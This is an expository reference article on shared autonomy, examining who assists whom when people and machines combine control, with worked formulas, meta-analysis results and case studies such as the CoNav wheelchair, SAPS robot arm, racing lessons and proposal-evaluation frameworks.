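The categories also require less ability from each party than Abbink and colleagues' definition of shared control, under which either party could do the task alone in ideal circumstances. Someone who uses a sip-and-puff device may be unable to pick up a cup without the arm. A technician who never learned to sand may still hear that a sander is pressing too lightly. On the machine's side, Hagenow and colleagues warn that a robot with a poor plan would need so many corrections that the person would save little effort. That limits where their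 method is worth using, but the person making those corrections is still assisting the robot.

### The final say and the measure of success

The party receiving help doesn't always have final authority. With input mixing in a car, the automation helps the driver but has final authority over the steering. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes a similar arrangement for a wheelchair. The goals are the user's, but the combined commands must also meet safety requirements. The system stays as close to the user's driving as those requirements allow.

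Authority varies just as much when a person helps a machine. Hagenow and colleagues' robot blocked corrections that would have pushed the tool off the edge of the surface, and weakened those that would have caused a collision as the tool approached or left the surface. A machine that receives suggested actions can reject them entirely, but an expert who takes over a car that is learning to drive has full control until they hand it back.

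Measures of success follow the categories more closely, with exceptions. *Helping People Through Space and Time* suggests comparing an assistive robot with the person doing the task unaided. Studies of people helping machines often compare the result with what the machine achieves alone, or measure what the machine can do afterwards on its own. The tray-stacking arm, for example, did its final trials without human help. A correction that a robot learns from can be worthwhile even if it comes too late to save the current attempt.

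The study of riveting, polishing and vinyl recorded how long people spent giving input and how demanding they found the work, measures that seem to belong to the other category. Helping a person can also have a long-term aim. *Helping People Through Space and Time* cites a 2012 classification by Jarrassé and colleagues that separates assistance from education. In education, the helper limits its own effort to encourage more from its partner. A rehabilitation robot might work this way, and the best measure of its success would be what the patient could do without it.

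### One blend, two corrections

The formula a system uses doesn't settle its category either. The weighted average of the person's input h and the machine's action r has two other forms:

(1 − a)h + ar = h + a(r − h) = r + (1 − a)(h − r).

The second expression starts with the person's input and adds a correction towards the machine's action. The third starts with the machine's action and adds a correction towards the person's input. In the earlier steering example, the driver turned the wheel 10 degrees, the controller would have chosen 4, and each had half the weight. The two forms give

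10 + 0.5 × (4 − 10) = 7 and 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7.

Either the machine has reduced the driver's steering angle by 3 degrees, or the driver has increased the machine's by 3 degrees. The car turns the same way either way, so we can't tell from its path which description is better.

One could call whichever party makes the smaller change the helper, but this rule gives no answer when the weights are equal, and the driver and the machine could swap roles halfway round a bend if the weight changed. If the machine's weight were 0.9, the car would steer at 4.6 degrees. The machine would have taken 5.4 degrees off the driver's angle and the driver would have added only 0.6 to the machine's, so the driver would seem to be the one making corrections.

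A correction can also be written as a blend, but less naturally. Suppose the sander plans to apply 10 newtons and the person adds 3. An equal blend gives the same 13 newtons if the person's input counts as a request for 16. With a machine weight of 0.75, it would have to count as a request for 22. But the person asked only for 3 newtons more than the sander was already using. A practical advantage of corrections is that the person doesn't have to supply a complete action.

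Researchers have used both formulas for machines that correct people and for people who correct machines. In residual policy learning, a trained policy adds corrections to another policy's actions. *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (2020) replaces that other policy with a person. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) also has the machine make the corrections. The operator provides the broad movement, and a "copilot" adjusts the robot's alignment and contact with objects. Singh and colleagues use the same kind of sum, but with a person correcting the machine.

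*BlenDAgger*, by contrast, uses the weighted average, Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for helping a person, to collect corrections that train a robot to act on its own. The robot follows its own policy until a person intervenes. During the intervention, the person gets more weight if their action differs from the robot's, if the robot is in an unfamiliar situation or if the person pushes hard. When two of the researchers provided the corrections, the resulting policies succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often on two real tasks than policies trained by HG-DAgger, in which the person takes over completely. Corrections from 14 novices led to smaller gains.

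### What happens without input

A better way to tell the categories apart is to ask what happens when one party gives no input. This test is original to this reference. If the person stops and the task continues, the machine's action is the default, and the person is assisting the machine. If the machine stops and the person can still carry on, perhaps less well, the person's action is the default, and the machine is assisting the person.

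In Collier and colleagues' version of the task, the joystick sets the arm's speed, so the arm stops if the person lets go halfway to a cup. If the machine's guidance fails, the person can still steer the arm towards the cup. The machine is therefore assisting the person.

The person is assisting the machine here. If the technician lets go of the knob, the sander keeps pressing with 10 newtons and finishes the board. Without the plan, the technician could still use the knob to change the force but couldn't move the sander across the wood.

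The test shows whose action is the default, but not whether that action would succeed. Without input, the robot in Hagenow and colleagues' study would have completed its movements with every built-in fault uncorrected.

The test gives no clear answer for a blend in which the machine has most of the weight. When the person releases the joystick, h becomes zero and the formula leaves u = ar. If the machine would move at 10 centimetres per second and has a weight of 0.9, the hand keeps moving towards the cup at 9 centimetres per second. By the test, the machine's action is now the default, even though the arm is still moving to fetch what the person wants.

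Earlier in the same movement, when the machine was unsure of the goal and its input had no weight, releasing the joystick would have stopped the hand. The test therefore classifies individual moments more reliably than whole systems. A small design choice can also change the result. Collier and colleagues' arm would stop even if the machine's input had a weight of 0.9, because the arm used the blend only for direction.

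A lack of input can also be ambiguous. A released joystick may mean the person wants the arm to stop, or only that they have nothing to add. In expert intervention learning, the robot treats an expert's inaction as approval.

A driverless car waiting for a person's advice is also hard to classify. The test gives a more sensible answer when applied to the whole journey than to the minute the car spends waiting. During that minute, the car may stay where it is unless advice comes, which makes the person's input look like the default, but the car drove itself until it got stuck and will drive itself again afterwards.

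### Whether the pair does better than either alone

Asmar and Kochenderfer's standard is that a pair should outperform each party alone, so testing whether a pair meets it requires two baselines, the person alone and the machine alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call the result *human augmentation* when the pair does better than the human alone, *AI augmentation* when it does better than the AI alone, and *synergy* when it does better than both.

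The most natural goal of assisting the human is human augmentation, and the most natural goal of assisting the machine is AI augmentation. Neither implies synergy. If a person scores 50 alone, a machine scores 80 alone and the pair scores 70, the machine has helped the person but would have done better without them.

The 2024 meta-analysis combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated 370 effect sizes using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with an adjustment for small samples. A g of 0.5 means the pair scored half a standard deviation higher than the baseline.

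A later meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. Few of these studies were in the earlier analysis. Only 171 of the effect sizes have a measurement of the AI working alone, so the finding on synergy depends on just 54 experiments. The table gives the averages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| The pair compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
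|---|---|---|
| The human alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of the human and the AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

Both analyses found that people did better with AI than without it, but that the human-AI pair did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The gain over people working alone is probably somewhat inflated. The 2024 analysis found signs that studies were more likely to be published if the pair beat the human, and in the 2026 analysis smaller experiments reported larger gains. Neither analysis found significant signs of this bias when comparing the pair with the better of the two.

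Another weakness of the 2026 analysis is that AI agents searched for the studies, selected them and extracted the data, while the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduced the loss against the better party from −0.35 to −0.20, but didn't reverse it.

The averages also combine opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, the pair did better than either party alone when the human was better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one study cited in the analysis, which used the same design for several tasks, people alone were right 55% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. At classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging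 when to trust the AI.

That explanation requires the person to make the final choice, as happened in more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. On average, people and machines together did worse on these tasks than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). On creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, they did better (g = 0.19), but this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

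Someone judging a hotel review sees one recommendation and gives one answer, but in continuous control, such as steering a robot arm, a person acts many times a second and sees the results. They can correct a mistake before it matters, but they have less time to consider whether the machine is right. If the machine's input is blended with theirs, it affects the movement whether they trust it or not.

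Combining two movements can also produce a movement that neither party chose, whereas a pair deciding whether a review is fake or genuine will usually give an answer that the person or the AI would have given alone. If the person steers 2 degrees too far left and the machine 2 degrees too far right, the average is exactly right, but if they steer safely round opposite sides of a post, the average hits it. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) calls blending "catastrophically suboptimal" in such cases and warns that such cases can be very hard to predict. A pair can therefore do much better or much worse than either party alone, depending on how their errors combine.

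In much of shared autonomy, it is hard to define a baseline for either the person alone or the machine alone. A robotic arm that doesn't know which of two cups the person wants can only guess, so alone it would fetch the right one half the time. Some of its users couldn't fetch either cup without it. If the two together succeeded nine times in ten, they would do much better than either alone. The 2024 analysis excludes tasks that one party can't do alone, so it leaves out some of the cases where combining a person and a machine can help most.

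The division of work may matter too. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned separate subtasks to the human and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87. In the 2026 analysis, division of labour was associated with better results against both baselines, though Vaccaro and colleagues caution that other features of those experiments could explain this. Many shared-control systems divide the work this way, but doing so doesn't guarantee a gain. In Hagenow and colleagues' riveting task, people took far longer with divisible control than by hand.

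Direct evidence on control is scarce because, as Abbink and colleagues note, researchers have usually compared shared control only with manual control. These comparisons show whether the machine helps the person, but not whether it would do better alone.

The simulations of action suggestions come closer to a full test. A robot that follows every suggestion effectively does what the suggester would have done alone, so that robot's reward can serve as the second baseline. In RockSample, the robot that updated its beliefs did better with each of the three better-informed suggesters than without suggestions. But the robot and suggester together beat both baselines only when the suggester was 75% sure of each rock's quality.

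## Cases that fit both categories, and other ways to divide the field

A powered wheelchair can steer clear of a doorframe while its user drives. The CoNav Chair, a research wheelchair developed mainly at the University of Michigan, instead drives itself, and the user steps in with a joystick when something looks wrong. In *CoNav Chair*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this shared control and describe the user's input as "corrective feedback".

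The user picks a destination on a screen, and the chair plans a route from a map. While it is driving, the user can push the joystick to change its speed or direction. The chair then aims for a mixture of two paths,

s = w·s_user + (1 − w)·s_route,

where s_user is the path that the joystick commands would produce, s_route is the planned route and w is the user's weight. A controller follows the mixture as closely as it can while avoiding obstacles.

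The weight grows with k, the number of joystick signals within a set period. The paper gives the formula as 1 − eᵏ, which is never above zero and so can't be a weight between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues probably meant 1 − e⁻ᵏ. The weight would then be 0 with no signals, 0.63 after one and 0.95 after three.

If the user does nothing, the wheelchair keeps moving towards the destination, so the test of what happens without input classes the user as assisting the machine. But the destination is the user's, and someone who finds a wheelchair tiring to drive would say the chair was helping them.

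### What the wheelchair study measured

Twenty-one people without disabilities took the chair down a corridor with eight whiteboards arranged in a zigzag and two inflatable dummies. The start and end points were about 25 metres apart. Each person made two runs in each mode, so there were 42 runs per mode.

| Mode | Collisions in all runs | Average time (seconds) | Joystick use |
|---|---|---|---|
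| Manual | 27 | 92.1 | 61.2% |
| Autonomous | 158 | 72.8 | none |
| Shared | 18 | 72.5 | 14.0% |

The shared and manual modes both had significantly fewer collisions than the autonomous mode (p < 0.001), but the difference between those two modes (18 and 27) was not significant (p = 0.126). The shared mode was significantly faster than the manual mode and about as fast as the autonomous one.

Who helped whom therefore depends on the measure. The pair was about 20 seconds faster than the person driving alone, with no clear change in safety, so the machine helped the person drive faster. The pair also had about a ninth as many collisions as the machine alone, in about the same time, so the person helped the machine drive more safely. The pair didn't clearly beat both parties on either measure, but it was about as fast as the machine and at least about as safe as the person.

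Part of this result may come from practice. Everyone used the manual mode first, the autonomous mode second and the shared mode last, so they knew the corridor best when they shared control. The average times also leave out nine runs that ended early because of a collision, five of them in the shared mode. The autonomous chair hit something almost four times per run, so it was also easy to improve on. With a better planner, the user might have had little to correct, and the same chair would have looked more like a machine helping a person.

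Fifteen participants preferred the shared mode, six preferred manual control and none preferred the autonomous mode. Several complained of a delay between the joystick and the chair, which led them to push too far and then correct themselves.

### Steering a pretrained policy

*SAPS*, the system that combines teleoperation with a pretrained vision-language-action model, is hard to classify for similar reasons. Whenever the person gives no input, the model has full control of the robot arm. When the person uses the controller, one of three rules applies: the person takes over completely, the two inputs get equal weight, or the weight depends on how well they agree. In the last case, the model's weight is

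a = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos φ)),

where φ is the angle between the person's movement and the model's. If both move the same way, the model's weight is 0.998. If they move in opposite directions, it is 0.002, which gives the person almost full control. At right angles the weight is 0.5, so the arm takes the average, with the same risk of hitting an obstacle as a wheelchair that averages two routes round a post. The researchers acknowledge this risk.

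They tested the system with operators who had different levels of skill and on tasks that varied in how hard they were for the model. The table shows success rates, given as a range where they tested all three rules.

| Setting | Model alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirteen people with a real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3% to 77.4% |
| Expert operation, simulated tasks altered to confuse the model | 15.0% | 98.8% | 92.6% to 97.4% |
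| Simulated kitchen, chains of five short tasks | 91.3% | 47.4% | 94.9% |

With the real arm, the person and the machine together did significantly better than either did alone, so each was helping the other. This is the result that Asmar and Kochenderfer want from shared autonomy. However, the participants watched the arm through a webcam, which probably made it harder for them to operate alone.

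In the altered simulated tasks, experts hardly needed the model to succeed, but it saved them time. Successful trials took 11 to 13 seconds on average with shared control and 46 seconds with teleoperation. In the kitchen, the model already performed well, and a person giving input in only 13.7% of steps raised the success rate by a few percentage points. The time limit there also lowered the success rate of people working alone, who succeeded in 86.8% of tasks when they had three times as long.

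The rules for combining the inputs were much the same throughout, but how well each party could do the task varied, and this changed who helped whom. A designer therefore can't determine which party will help the other from the software alone.

One user, a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia who was very experienced with robots, operated the arm from his home. In simulation, shared control raised his success rate and shortened his tasks. With the real arm, he was 15.5% faster with shared control and equally successful, but reported a higher workload. He preferred teleoperation in both settings. The no-input test would class him as the model's assistant, which is an odd label because the test, though correct about what the arm does when he stops, doesn't account for why he is using it.

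### Influencing what the model proposes

SAPS changes only what the arm does with the model's output. Other methods feed the person's input into the process that generates the action. In their survey, Hagenow and colleagues describe Inference-Time Policy Steering, in which a person marks points, sketches a path or gives the robot a small push. This input makes some of the model's possible movements more likely, without retraining the model. *Assistron* (2026) also uses the person's input while generating the action. According to the SAPS paper, it automatically identifies the phases of a task in which a person needs to intervene and uses the person's commands to guide the model.

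Yoneda and colleagues' diffusion copilot moves a person's action towards expert behaviour. Policy steering reverses these roles, so the network generates the action and the person's input moves it towards what they want. The same kind of network can therefore be used in either category.

The SAPS paper compares its method with policy steering on 34 simulated kitchen tasks, using a smaller model. The model succeeded 45% of the time alone, 66% with Inference-Time Policy Steering, 80% with DynaGuide, another steering method, and 93% with SAPS. The comparison probably favours SAPS because its operator could keep correcting the arm during the task, while the other two methods steered it towards a specified position or a desired future state. The results show how useful live corrections can be, but not that combining actions afterwards is generally better than guiding the model.

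### Partners who swap roles

Two people carrying a table often take turns leading. The person walking forwards may choose the path through a doorway, and the other may take over to set the table down. Paul Evrard and Abderrahmane Kheddar proposed a model of this in 2009 for people and robots that handle an object together. Each partner has a leading behaviour L and a following behaviour F, and acts on a mixture of them:

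u = αL + (1 − α)F.

The formula resembles linear blending, but α mixes one partner's leading and following behaviours instead of two partners' commands. Each partner has their own α, and the two need not add up to 1. If the person's α is 1 and the robot's is 0, the person leads and the robot follows. If both are 1, both try to lead and may pull against each other. If both are 0, each waits for the other.

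If the follower assists the leader, the direction of help reverses whenever the partners swap roles, so a single label for the whole task would hide these changes. The no-input test doesn't help either. The table falls if either partner lets go, so neither partner's action is the default.

The follower also may not always be the assistant. Suppose a person wants the table in the next room but can't see the doorway behind them. The robot may assist by leading for a few steps to get the table through. To classify this case, we would have to specify whether "assistance" means helping with the movement or with the goal.

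### Assistance meant to teach

In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) used shared control to teach people to drive round a simulated racetrack. The machine assists the human, but the goal is for the human to need less assistance afterwards. If the machine did all the difficult steering, the lap would be fast but the person would not learn to drive well.

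The student first drives with and without help. The automated driver's commands, based on laps by an experienced driver, get 80% of the weight in the assisted laps. The system then looks for the skill that improves most with help, on the theory that this is the one the student is most ready to learn. For a skill z, it calculates

readiness(z) = Σᵢ p(z, i) × (score with help on part i − score without help on part i).

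Here i is a part of the track and p(z, i) is the probability that this part calls for skill z. In an invented example, a bend calls for steering with probability 0.9 and throttle with probability 0.1, while a straight calls for them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. If help raises a student's score by 5 on the bend and 1 on the straight, readiness is 4.7 for steering and 1.3 for throttle, so the student should practise steering.

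During practice, the student fully controls the chosen skill, while the machine's input has 80% of the weight on the other controls. A student who is practising throttle and does nothing will not move, however well the machine steers. The no-input test therefore gives a different result for each control, even though the machine is clearly the teacher.

Srivastava and colleagues tested the estimates of readiness on the first 20 of their 50 participants. The estimates matched a professional coach's choices more than 90% of the time when the machine gave strong assistance. The other 30 participants either practised alone for five minutes or got help aimed at one skill. All 30 then drove three laps without assistance. Compared with their first laps, average lap time fell by 29 seconds with targeted help and 11 seconds with practice alone. The number of times the car crossed the lane lines or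 left the track fell by 33.5 with targeted help and 3.4 with practice alone. Both differences between the groups were significant.

The students who got targeted help learned more in the short term, but it is unclear how much the choice of skill contributed, because no group got the same kind of help with a randomly chosen skill. The final laps came right after practice, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

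Expert intervention learning has the same structure with the roles reversed. A person takes over from a car so that it will need fewer takeovers later. In both cases, a helper who is teaching may have to allow mistakes that a helper who only wanted a good result would prevent. The two categories are based on who helps whom, so they don't distinguish teaching from getting a good result.

### Software agents that ask for help and give it

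With software agents, who helps whom can change from one message to the next. Mirsky and colleagues describe a personal assistant that organises its user's week. It might help the user by moving a routine appointment without asking, but check before cancelling an important meeting. The user then helps the agent by answering, and that help is part of the agent's effort to help the user.

In Anthropic's figures on Claude Code, the agent stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, so such exchanges seem to be a normal part of the work. Calling the whole session "assistance to the human" would describe its purpose correctly but leave out much of what the user does.

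Mirsky and colleagues also distinguish whether a user's feedback is about one action, a mistaken inference about a goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable assistance. The correction "never cancel a meeting without asking me" limits the agent's authority. Unlike most pushes on a robot arm, it changes how the user and the agent share decisions from then on.

The assistant may also have to negotiate with other people. If it persuades a colleague to accept an inconvenient time, it helps its user but makes things worse for the colleague. Asmar and Kochenderfer's categories describe two agents whose inputs serve a task, and don't obviously cover a third person who is affected by the result and wants something else.

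### Proposing, evaluating and executing

*From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) divides such exchanges into three stages rather than starting from the question of who assists whom. One party proposes an action, the other evaluates it, and the result determines which action is carried out.

The rules for the exchange depend on its context, which consists of the level of autonomy and the attention available for evaluating the proposal. An "interpretation function" takes both parties' moves and the context and returns one of several outcomes. Two of these are especially relevant to the direction of help:

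- In an *advisory* interaction, the robot proposes an action. If the human accepts it, the human carries it out. Otherwise, the human does something else.
- In an *authorization* interaction, the robot also proposes an action, but it carries the action out itself if the human accepts. If the human refuses, control passes to the human.

The other three are teleoperation, full autonomy and recovery, a fallback for when the interaction fails, for example because the human isn't paying attention.

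Shekhar and colleagues illustrate the framework with a choice of three bridges. The human plans with a discount factor of 0.2, which gives later rewards little weight, and the robot plans with 0.99. Acting alone, the human would take a safe bridge worth 15 + 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 16.6, and the robot would take a second bridge, worth about 120 to it. The robot advises the human to take the third bridge, which gives an immediate reward of −15 but leads to a reward of 150 with a probability of 0.99. Under the robot's discount factor, that bridge is worth −15 + 0.99 × 0.99 × 150, or about 132.

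If the human accepts with probability ρ, the advice has an expected value of

132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ).

This beats full autonomy only if ρ is at least about 0.90. The value is 126 when ρ is 0.95 and 40 when ρ is 0.2. Good advice can therefore be worse than no collaboration if the other party is unlikely to take it.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because it uses the robot's discount factor to value the accepted bridge and the human's to value the rejected one. Using 0.99 for both raises the value of the safe bridge to about 22.9 and lowers the threshold only to about 0.89, so the conclusion still holds.

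The human has an understandable reason to refuse, because with a discount factor of 0.2 the proposed bridge is worth 14.7, slightly less than the safe one. Shekhar and colleagues contrast this with Asmar and Kochenderfer's method, in which both parties share an objective and a suggestion provides information about the world. Here the evaluator may reject a proposal because it wants something different or doesn't look as far ahead.

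In a larger grid simulation, the best advice also depended on the human's attention. At one position, the best advice was "left" when attention was low and "down", towards the more rewarding bridge, when it was high. The estimated chance that the human would accept "down" rose from 0.47 at the lowest level of attention to 0.86 at the highest. A formula generated these probabilities, and no people took part, so the results illustrate the model but don't show that people respond this way.

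### What the proposal framework shows about direction

In both advisory and authorization interactions, the robot proposes and the human evaluates, but the help seems to go in opposite directions. In an advisory interaction, the robot helps a human who is doing the task. In an authorization interaction, the robot does the task and the human helps by checking its choice. To tell who is assisting whom, one therefore needs to know who carries out the proposal as well as who made it.

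Authorization is also a hard case for the no-input test. The robot can't act on its proposal until the human responds, which makes its action look less like the default. But the robot may need only the human's permission. A person who approves every command from a software agent is controlling it, which is different from helping it choose a better command.

Asmar and Kochenderfer's work reverses the roles, so that the person proposes and the machine evaluates. The roles are also reversed when a Waymo car receives advice that it may reject. The general form of the framework could represent this, since it defines moves for two agents without specifying which is human. But in the version that Shekhar and colleagues work out, the human can only execute an action, authorize one, request advice or do nothing, and so cannot give advice.

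The framework is less suited to continuous control. When control is blended, the person and the machine act together many times a second, and neither waits for the other to evaluate a proposal. There is no separate act of evaluation, even if every blended movement is called a modified proposal. The framework also assumes the human's attention is known, and it doesn't specify what the robot should learn from a refusal. A robot whose proposal was refused because of a hidden obstacle could make the same proposal again.

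Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary Markov decision process can produce the same behaviour if its transition probabilities include the chance that a proposal is accepted. They claim that their approach has the advantage of letting a designer change the rule for evaluating proposals in one place. They leave it to future research to measure how much work this saves.

### Dividing a system into its parts

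*A Review of Intent Detection, Arbitration, and Communication Aspects of Shared Control* (Losey, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) divides each system into three parts. Two, intent detection and arbitration, are much the same as Dragan and Srinivasa's components. The third, feedback, tells the person about the task, the surroundings or the robot's suggested movement. The review covers people and robots in physical contact, including contact through a shared object or a remote control that transmits forces.

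One of its examples is a person and a robot moving a bulky table. The robot uses force sensors and a model of the task to detect the person's intent, an adjustable parameter allocates the roles, and the person feels the robot's response through the table. Role swapping fits this description well, because changing the leader only changes the arbitration.

The same three parts show how the other cases differ. The CoNav Chair has the user's destination from the start and uses the joystick to detect changes to the route. Its users complained about feedback because they felt the chair's response too late. SAPS has no separate intent detection and responds directly to the person's commands. In the racing lessons, the machine assumes that the student wants to drive like the expert, so it doesn't need to infer a goal. It must still estimate what the student can learn, which none of the three parts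 covers. The personal assistant also has to detect intent and divide authority, but it falls outside the review's scope because it has no physical connection with its user.

This division makes it easier to find a fault in a design, but it hides the fact that the person can also provide information about the task. In the framework, the robot detects the person's intent and gives the person feedback. If someone pushes a robot arm away from a glass that its camera can't see, the push is evidence about the glass as well as the intended movement, but the framework has no separate place for what it shows about the glass.

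Losey and colleagues draw another distinction, between rehabilitation robots that replace a lost ability, such as a prosthetic arm, and those that help the patient recover it. Both assist the human, but they need different designs because a prosthesis should work with its user indefinitely, while a recovery robot should eventually become unnecessary. The distinction also applies to the racing lessons.

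### Dividing the field by benefit

Hagenow and colleagues sorted 195 papers by four benefits. Because the benefits can overlap, the researchers assigned each paper to the benefit that best matched its technical approach.

The resulting counts can't show how much of the field belongs to each direction of assistance. The largest group, the 111 papers on improving human input, consists mostly of machines that help people, such as arms that infer a goal or filter out a surgeon's tremor. The other 84 papers are harder to divide:

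- Minimising input (43 papers) includes both simple controls for complicated arms, where the machine helps the person, and interfaces for correcting an autonomous robot, where the person helps the machine.
- Minimising time (31 papers) includes robots that ask for help and "autocomplete" systems in which the robot finishes what the person began.
- Maximising output (10 papers) includes robots that request supervision when they get stuck, and swarms that spread out or fight fires according to one person's intentions.

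Dividing these papers by direction would require rereading each one, and some would still fit both categories. The survey also covers only three general robotics outlets over five years, so its percentages may not hold for cars or surgery, which have specialised publications.

The benefit categories group the CoNav Chair with a simplified joystick because both reduce how much a person has to do, which may matter more to a buyer than who corrects whom. SAPS could go under minimising input because its users intervene less than half the time, or under improving input because it makes their control more successful. The personal assistant mainly saves time. A robot that helps to carry a table would probably come under minimising input, because the survey places some systems that divide physical work between a person and a robot there.

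The racing lessons fit none of the four well. They improve the student's later input, when the machine is no longer helping, and may make the student work harder during the lesson.

### Forms of autonomy and who takes the initiative

Some ways of dividing the field focus more on the robot's autonomy than on the assistance. In 2024, Kim, Anthis and Sebo at the University of Chicago distinguished six forms of robot autonomy. Operational, intentional and shared autonomy depend on how the robot and people are involved while the robot is running. Non-deterministic autonomy concerns people's involvement before it runs, and cognitive and physical autonomy concern how the robot's autonomy is expressed.

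The CoNav Chair, SAPS, the table-carrying robot and the racing lessons all involve shared autonomy, so that label doesn't separate them. The other forms can add detail that the division by direction ignores, such as how people shaped the SAPS model through training long before anyone picked up a controller. The personal assistant isn't a robot, but one could ask similar questions about its training and its choices.

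In Jiang and Arkin's (2015) account of mixed-initiative interaction, people and robots can take the initiative from each other or give it up during a mission. The initiative can concern anything from a small movement to the mission's goal, and it is mixed only if each party has permission to take it.

By that standard, role swapping and the personal assistant are good examples of mixed initiative if the robot or agent may decide for itself when to lead or act. SAPS is a less clear example because the person can interrupt the model at any time, but under the takeover rule the model gets control back only when the person stops intervening. The CoNav Chair's user sets the destination and decides when to intervene, while the chair handles the route and obstacles. In the racing lessons, the system chooses the skill and the student controls it.

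The table shows these placements side by side. They are inferences from the descriptions of the systems, and the researchers who built them may classify them differently.

| Case | Who assists whom | Intent, arbitration and feedback | Main benefit to the person | Who takes the initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNav Chair | Each assists the other, on different measures | All present, but feedback is late | Less input | Person sets the goal and intervenes; chair drives |
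| SAPS | Depends on their relative skill | No separate intent detection | Less or better input | Person interrupts; model resumes |
| Carrying a table | Can change during the task | All present | Probably less input | Either partner |
| Racing lessons | Machine assists the person | No part for judging what the student can learn | Skill after the lesson | System chooses the skill; student practises it |
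| Personal assistant | Changes with each exchange | Outside the review's scope | Less time | Either party |

Shared autonomy systems can be divided by who takes the initiative. This separates a robot that asks for help from one whose user has to notice the problem, although in both cases the person helps the machine. The division doesn't show whether taking the initiative was useful, because it puts an assistant that interrupts its user with a needless question in the same group as one that prevents a serious mistake.
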